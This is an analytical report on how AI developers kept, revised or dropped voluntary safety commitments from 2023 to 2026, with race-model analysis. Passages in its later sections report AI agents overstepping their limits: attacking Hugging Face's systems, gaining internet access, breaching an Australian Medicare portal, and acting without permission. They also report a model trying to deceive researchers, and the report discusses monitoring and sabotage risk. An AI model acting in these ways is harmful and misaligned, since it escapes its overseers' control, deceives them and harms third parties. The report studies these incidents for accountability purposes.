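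The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These companies may take safety more seriously than the rest, but they also build the kind of model the White House had in mind and have the staff to write long reports about it.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed another set of voluntary commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below the limits it had set. The promise to publish is easy to check. Twelve of the 20 had a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and the other eight faced no penalty. Elon Musk's company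 xAI published a draft in time for the summit and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that date and published the final version in August 2025.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing this first release as experimental, and did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute was partly about what counts as a release, and nobody had the authority to settle it.

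### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a developer changing its promises, because Anthropic keeps the old versions and a log of the changes online. Anthropic introduced the policy in September 2023 and later described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The first version grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered models at the time and ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones, but Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

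The policy always had an escape clause. It originally applied only in an emergency, but in the second version, released in October 2024, Anthropic widened it to cover something close to ordinary competition. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic also promised that if it used the wider clause to lower its own safeguards, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

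The policy still affected what the company did. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that its models had passed the threshold. A company looking for an excuse to wait could have used that uncertainty. Anthropic also says that the costs were reasonable, so this is evidence that it kept a promise that was not very burdensome.

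Anthropic has admitted to some small breaches of its safety policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days past the three-month limit, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse.

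Another revision is harder to assess. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, or against any insiders working for a foreign state. Before that, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were the most sophisticated state-backed ones. The standard took effect later that month. The text of the change doesn't show whether Anthropic was correcting a requirement that no company could meet or lowering it because Anthropic would soon have to meet it.

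### What version 3.0 changed

In early 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a different threshold, the ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher at the company. For any model that crossed it, the policy required an "affirmative case", a document explaining how the company had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, dropping both the threshold and the requirement to write an affirmative case.

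The table sets out the main changes, following Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic implied that it would pause | No promise to pause |
| Threshold for automated AI research | A model that does a junior researcher's work, with a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | One threshold, for two years of progress in one year |
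| Duty at that threshold | An affirmative case that risks are acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals in a published roadmap |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Expected of Anthropic at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Regular public reporting | Mainly a report with each new model | Also a Risk Report every three to six months |

A Risk Report assesses the overall danger from a developer's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic also kept some promises that do not depend on rivals, such as maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and it promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that are clearly better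 and cost about the same.

The change in Anthropic's starting point may matter more than any single item. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. If nobody can agree on what rivals are doing, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas under the old policy the strong ones would have.

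### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which a careful company that stops alone loses its influence and lets a careless one take the lead. Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to meet some of the higher requirements. It cited a RAND report that found that stopping theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

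Anthropic could have foreseen this problem in 2023, and the escape clause suggests that it did. It says it had hoped that governments would see the danger and act by the time models became so dangerous, but that they have so far been slow to act. In June 2026 it suggested that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*.

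Anthropic had also found that its thresholds were much vaguer in practice than on paper. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

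Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity. One argument for it is that if declaring a model dangerous triggers a very expensive safeguard, or even a halt, the people who decide have a reason not to declare it, and the public may get a false picture of the risk. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

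The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. This works only if he cannot untie himself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, and other critics replied that the policy did not bind Anthropic in this way. They argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. Whether it pauses then depends on whether its leaders want to when the time comes, which is what outsiders had wanted to learn from the policy. Some critics added that they had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause. Karnofsky answered that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change a great deal.

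The critics are right that the promise was only weakly binding. In the condition qF + R ≥ G, a voluntary policy has no formal penalty (F), so compliance depends on the loss of reputation (R). A company that can rewrite its policy can revise a promise instead of breaking it. Revision usually harms its reputation less, since the company can explain the change at length and date it before any breach. The prospect of even this smaller loss was enough, perhaps with the help of Anthropic's culture, to get the ASL-3 safeguards built, but not the much more expensive safeguards at higher levels.

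Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, had mixed views of the change. At first they disliked it, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought the company could either keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger.

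They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. They worried, too, about how much the new reports rely on Anthropic's own account of itself. That worry soon gained some support. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low catastrophic risk from automated research. This criticism of the argument does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. But the argument's quality matters because, under the new policy, it is a large part of what the public got in exchange for the pause commitment.

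Anthropic has done fairly well on the non-binding goals. Within about six weeks of the rewrite, it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had planned and finished an internal report on how its data retention rules could better support its safeguards. In October it finished an automated method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards. This goal was a real test because Anthropic had begun with only "moderate confidence" of success. But Anthropic chose the goals and judged for itself whether it had met them, and none of these three required it to hold back a product.

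### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic meets the new threshold for automated research if it observes or expects as much improvement in AI capabilities in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. Zinner explains that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling. A single model could also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

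In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its AI R&D at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. A threshold this hard to measure leaves the company a lot of discretion. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

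On 9 November, Anthropic said in the technical report for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in an amended share prospectus that the company as a whole had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so the most important declaration yet made under the policy appeared in a financial document. Companies can be liable for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, and that risk may have contributed as much to the disclosure as the policy did.

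Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, but not to stop or slow anything. These goals include keeping central records of all its critical development work, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and systematically assessing whether its models behave as intended. More demanding measures, such as making a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, are only recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy in force a year earlier would probably have required an affirmative case after the same finding.

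The prospectus said Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". The July version of the policy was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, so the company had not tightened its rules in response.

Anthropic did slow down, however. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. It was moving more than 100 additional employees from building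 models to safety and security work.

Neither Lotz nor Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, connects the delay with the threshold. If there was no connection, Anthropic did more than its policy required, as it had with Mythos Preview. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors did not mind the delay and that it hurt Anthropic less than Amodei's description implies. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news. Anthropic was also facing protests and public criticism from safety groups, which gave it another reason to show restraint.

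Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days voluntarily, roughly a fifth of what it wants the law to require of everyone. This shows a company that supports a rule taking only a limited step toward it while its rivals are free to do nothing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is another promise to pause, but a weaker one than the 2023 promise. It sets no threshold, and only Anthropic can judge whether the condition has been met.

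Events since February are some evidence for Karnofsky's point about incentives. Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold once doing so no longer triggered demanding duties, and it relied on a forecast when it could have waited for firmer data. Critics can reply that Anthropic made the declaration because it had few consequences. Both explanations are probably correct, and together they mean that the public gets a more candid warning but a weaker response. Anthropic's candour also had limits, since METR already thought, when reviewing the August report, that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July.

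### Changes at other developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades developers on safety, found that four leading developers had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Anthropic's rewrite of its pledge was the most public of these changes, but not the first.

Google DeepMind said in its original framework, from May 2024, that if a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take extra precautions. In its February 2025 revision, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic's revision a year later made a very similar division between the company's own plans and its advice to the industry.

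OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing any whose risk remained above "high". In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. That announcement requirement makes the clause more careful than Anthropic's was. OpenAI has also faced complaints about a promise it made outside the framework, to give a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very capable AI.

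Meta promised in its February 2025 framework to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level if it could not reduce the risk. But Meta defined its levels by whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already do the same, Meta's might not count as critical, so the definition works much like an unstated escape clause. xAI's main problem was delay. Its draft framework applied only to unspecified future models, so for six months after the Paris summit the company had no finished rules for the models it was selling.

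These clauses also depend on one another. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second may relax its rules in response, and a third can then cite both to justify relaxing its own. Safeguards across the industry may fall to the level of the weakest while every company follows its own framework, so an outsider who checked each company separately would find no broken promises.

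Developers have still paused work under weaker safety pledges. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. That summer it paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, the kind of risk its framework was designed to address. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model that it was using heavily inside the company. Withholding a model from customers does less for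 safety if the developer still uses it to build the next one.

### Broken, revised and withdrawn promises

A company breaks a promise if it violates a rule while the rule is in force. The clear breaches in this record are mostly small, such as Anthropic's tests that ran three days late and xAI's missed deadline. Serious accusations tend to end in disputes about wording, as with Google's experimental release and the complaint that Anthropic left out a required discussion of Mythos Preview's risks. Breaches may look rare partly because companies wrote the rules loosely and report many of the breaches themselves.

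Revision is much more common and harder to judge. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to fit the danger it had in mind, after admitting that many models had already passed the threshold on a literal reading. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects this to be normal. He thinks developers will move or otherwise ignore a line when a model that seems harmless technically crosses it, and will treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the line even if it technically hasn't. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds that "should not count", because outsiders can't rely much on commitments that developers keep only when they agree with them.

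One useful test is when a company revises a rule and whether the revision makes it stricter or weaker. A change made long before the rule applies to any model is more likely to be an honest correction. Anthropic weakened its insider standard in the month the standard came into force, and removed the junior-researcher threshold two weeks after conceding that it could barely rule out having crossed it. Neither change proves bad faith, and some of Anthropic's other revisions were stricter. But an outsider should expect rules to be least stable when they are about to become burdensome.

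Openly withdrawing a promise is the most honest of the three and can also do the most damage. Anthropic announced that it was giving up the pause commitment and explained why, so nobody who read the announcement would keep relying on it. But people who had already relied on it, for instance in deciding where to work, could not undo those decisions. A company can also withdraw from a promise without saying so. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. If one of them weakens its own pause pledge, that is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, even if the company never announces that it has left the Seoul commitments.

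### Whether reputation predicted the record

Anthropic has had the strongest reputation for safety among the large developers, and xAI one of the weakest. Their records on publishing safety frameworks match those reputations. Anthropic published the first framework of any company, eight months before the Seoul summit, and xAI was late. Reputation matches performance on the White House commitments less closely. OpenAI ranked first, ahead of Anthropic, and Meta and Amazon were among the top six although neither was especially known for caution.

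Reputation did not help predict whether developers would keep the promise that was hardest to keep. Anthropic was the company best known for its pause commitment, and it dropped the commitment less than two and a half years after making it. Anyone who ranked developers by reputation in 2023 would have expected Anthropic to be the last to drop such a commitment.

However, counting broken promises is unfair to companies that promise a lot, because a developer that never offers to pause can't break that promise. Anthropic also publishes a log of its changes and admits small failures, which gives critics more to find. It makes more sense to compare what developers did in similar circumstances, and Anthropic looks better in that comparison. It held back Mythos Preview when no rule required it to, gave outside evaluators employee-like access within about three months of promising to, and delayed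 its next model. OpenAI also held back a model and paused some training in 2026, so the two companies differ less than their reputations suggest.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds to Amodei's claim that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not, and that events sometimes force it to act. In October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded from the share prospectus that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own, apart from letting in the evaluators. About a month later, it announced the six-week delay. Although he had read the company's statements closely, they were a poor guide to its next decision, this time because it did more than they suggested.

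## Whether competition overrides a careful culture

A developer can be sincere about safety and still take less care than it would like because it fears losing to a less careful rival. People who accept this argument expect competition to override both a good culture and voluntary promises, and conclude that only rules binding every developer will help. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* quotes Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, as saying that companies race "even when they're led by people with goodwill", because those that don't keep up will disappear. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, likewise writes that every frontier company underinvests in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

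### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

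Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can easily win by dropping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, and this gives

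s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the chance is zero.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 0.6, each team chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.15, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. But if they agreed to take full precautions, either team could raise its own payoff to about 0.62 by secretly lowering its safety level from 1 to 0.8, which is a reason to have someone enforce the agreement on both.

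| Version of the example | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.3 each | 70% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 0.2 each | 80% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0.6 each | 40% |
| Two teams, e = 1, and everyone knows both capabilities | Depends on the leader's margin | 80% |

The last row surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When teams can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. AI developers are probably closer to this case than to the one where teams have no information about capabilities, since they can test each other's models on the day of release.

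### The assumptions behind the result

Culture affects the model's results through e, which is measured on a scale from disaster to a team's own success. A team that dreads disaster more therefore has a smaller e. In the example, two teams with e of 0.3 or less would take full precautions, so the model does not show that competition always overrides good intentions.

However, a strong sense of mission can strengthen competitive pressure. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Bengio complains that each American company thinks only it would use AI morally. Staff who hold such beliefs will be more troubled by losing to a competitor, even if they care a great deal about safety.

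Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the two-team example can also be solved for teams with different levels. If one team has e = 0 and its rival has e = 1, the careful team chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the rival chooses 0.7. The careful team wins only 22% of the time, yet the chance of disaster is about 26%, down from 70% when both teams have e = 1, because the rival doesn't have to cut safety as much to win. If the careful team has e = 0.5 instead, the chance is about 57%. In this example, one careful developer makes the race safer even though it usually loses, which contradicts the claim that only rules for everyone help. A rule that made both teams take full precautions would still reduce the risk much further.

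The result also depends on who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, whoever caused it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only players who ignore safety bear the risk, so a careless player has more to fear. Some AI accidents, such as the theft of a developer's model weights, fit this second model.

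*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model than Armstrong and colleagues do, in which developers race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Intuitively, a company that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway gains little safety by holding back, and loses the prize. The two models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe can slow the race, and the answer depends partly on whether a developer thinks its own restraint would change the outcome.

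Amodei argues that precautions can also help a company compete. He describes a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals copy those practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also argues that the race to the top is not worthwhile if the best practices are still inadequate and Anthropic speeds up the whole field by competing.

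### Bengio's call to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio asked safety-minded staff to resign. He accepted that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources the public lacks. But he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that no company is ready to build very powerful AI safely, nor is the United States or China. He appealed to individuals because he doubted that governments would regulate in time. Bengio has an interest in such resignations because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit these people.

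One reply is that if careful people leave, the least careful will be in charge. The blogger Scott Alexander developed a version of this in *Against SURA* (short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). He would prefer a global pause. Failing that, he wants careful companies to stay as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make their models safer, and release them only when careless rivals are about to catch up.

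In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan to win the race, because both call for the people who think they are the good ones to go faster. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that public resignations obviously work. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) offers some support for this, linking OpenAI's more cautious mood in September partly to resignations and former researchers' warnings. That month Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. But the company had also just disclosed serious security incidents, so the resignations were not the only pressure on it.

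In the race model, resignations are harmful if they leave a company racing with a higher e, but the model leaves out the public pressure that resignations may create. The reply to Bengio is strongest for staff who can stop a release. Some staff at OpenAI may have had that influence in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back a model that month after its own researchers raised concerns.

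### OpenAI's pauses and delayed releases

OpenAI stopped work for safety reasons several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to an internal model after the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

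OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then restarted the runs one by one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total, but estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

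No regulator ordered the pause, but OpenAI had a strong reason of its own to fix its security, because another attack could have brought lawsuits and members of Congress had already proposed a law requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop after an incident, but weaker evidence that it would stop before one.

The delay to Astra came closer to that. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and would expand its tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model over such abilities. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit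 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it gave the most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers. With these safeguards, OpenAI kept a promise in its framework that it could have rewritten. Outsiders don't know when it had planned to launch, so they can't tell how long the delay was.

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, for 11 days. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI was willing to stop twice within about two months, but it had resumed work after the first pause with inadequate safeguards.

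OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at completing tasks but also more likely to act without permission. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company cancelled the launch and that the model had tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI gave up what it expected to be a major improvement, though nothing outside the company required it to.

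The cost was probably moderate, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that month, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers might also have rejected a model that deceived them. The announcement came the day before AI executives met President Trump, when it was useful to look responsible. Siddiqui also reports that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company with that shortage loses less by postponing another popular model, and it may be able to use some idle training chips to serve customers.

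### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

The clearest case of a developer accepting a financial loss involved pressure from a customer. In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that could also drive away other customers.

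Anthropic refused in late February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department went ahead with the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits, although critics thought they were weaker. Anthropic sued, telling the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked those actions.

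Nothing compelled Anthropic to refuse, and the government was punishing it for its caution. In the condition qF + R ≥ G, the penalty fell on the company that kept its promise, so only reputation or conviction could explain the choice. Reputation may have played a large part, since Anthropic's staff and many of its customers supported the refusal, and the Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. But the company could hardly have counted on that support when it refused, and it risked losing far more than the contract.

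Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same week. The race argument explains both decisions fairly well, but they are hard to explain if caution is a single quality. Refusing a customer cost Anthropic money but did not slow its research, whereas a pause would have let rivals overtake it. Anthropic may also have thought that its refusal would prevent some harmful uses, and that pausing alone would prevent very little.

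### Anthropic's training delay and the advantage of leading

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic also paused some training that summer. Benton thinks Anthropic was partly lucky to have had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

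Anthropic delayed the start of training by six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No law required the delay, and if no incident prompted it, as Amodei says, it is better evidence of caution than a pause to repair a known fault.

Anthropic was under little pressure to find cash when it delayed the training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had listed its shares 11 days earlier and raised $81 billion. It had also released new models that month. In the studies of older industries, injuries fell when companies gained cash, which suggests that Anthropic might behave differently in a year when money was short.

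A leading company may also want everybody to slow down. Amodei (2026) first called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits and said that some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and argues that the leading company should not decide how fast the industry goes. Karpf's point casts more doubt on the proposal than on a delay that Anthropic takes alone, because agreed limits would protect Anthropic's lead while such a delay puts it at risk.

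### Models held back or weakened before release

Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview off general sale is the best-known case of a developer withholding a finished model. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale in July 2025. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that OpenAI postponed its open model indefinitely for more safety tests, and that Altman said a model's weights can't be taken back once they are public. OpenAI released the model in early August, after a delay of only a few weeks. No rule required the tests, but a mistake would have been permanent, and an open model brings in little direct revenue.

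Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to make the model worse at hacking. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than the last one.

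Moonshot was not known for caution, and no publicly known rule forced it to remove the material. It planned to publish the weights, which would let users remove many other safeguards, so changing the training data was one of the few protections likely to last. It may also have wanted to avoid trouble with governments, and few ordinary customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers. The decision does not seem to have hurt Moonshot's competitive position much, since a month after it published the weights, the model ranked first among open-weight models on a general index of AI progress.

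### Late safety reports and a late warning

Other developers failed to take inexpensive precautions. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report and published one about six weeks later. Waiting for the report might have delayed either launch by days or weeks, but writing one costs very little compared with training the model.

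These cases fit the race argument if managers refused to delay a launch until the report was ready. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the companies gave the reports little priority. Google may have tested its model thoroughly without publishing the results, so a late report is stronger evidence of a lack of openness than of a lack of testing. No authority imposed a penalty for the delay in either case.

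OpenAI's slowness in reporting one incident is harder to excuse. In June 2026 one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An early warning would have embarrassed OpenAI and perhaps led to new regulation, but it would hardly have slowed the company in the race. It could have helped the government look for damage and close the security gap.

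Part of the delay may have come from slow detection, since OpenAI was not monitoring all its agents closely at the time. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI disclosed a lot, but much of it late. In August, it was announcing costly pauses while the Australian government still did not know about the breach, so a developer's willingness to pause is a poor guide to how quickly it will warn the people affected.

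### How much competition explains

The cases refute the strongest form of the argument, that competition always overrides caution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all made some sacrifice for safety that no law required. But competition may still limit how much they will sacrifice. The training pauses and release delays of known length lasted between 11 days and a little over six weeks. With the leading American companies so close together, none of these delays was likely to make a developer lose its place at the frontier. Refusing the Defense Department could have cost Anthropic far more money, but it did not slow the company's research.

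If this pattern holds, an outsider can expect a well-meaning developer to delay a model for some weeks, but not for six months while rivals go ahead. Longer precautions would need a rule that binds the rivals too. This conclusion is narrower than Bengio's, and it allows that culture may matter in smaller decisions, which are much more frequent.

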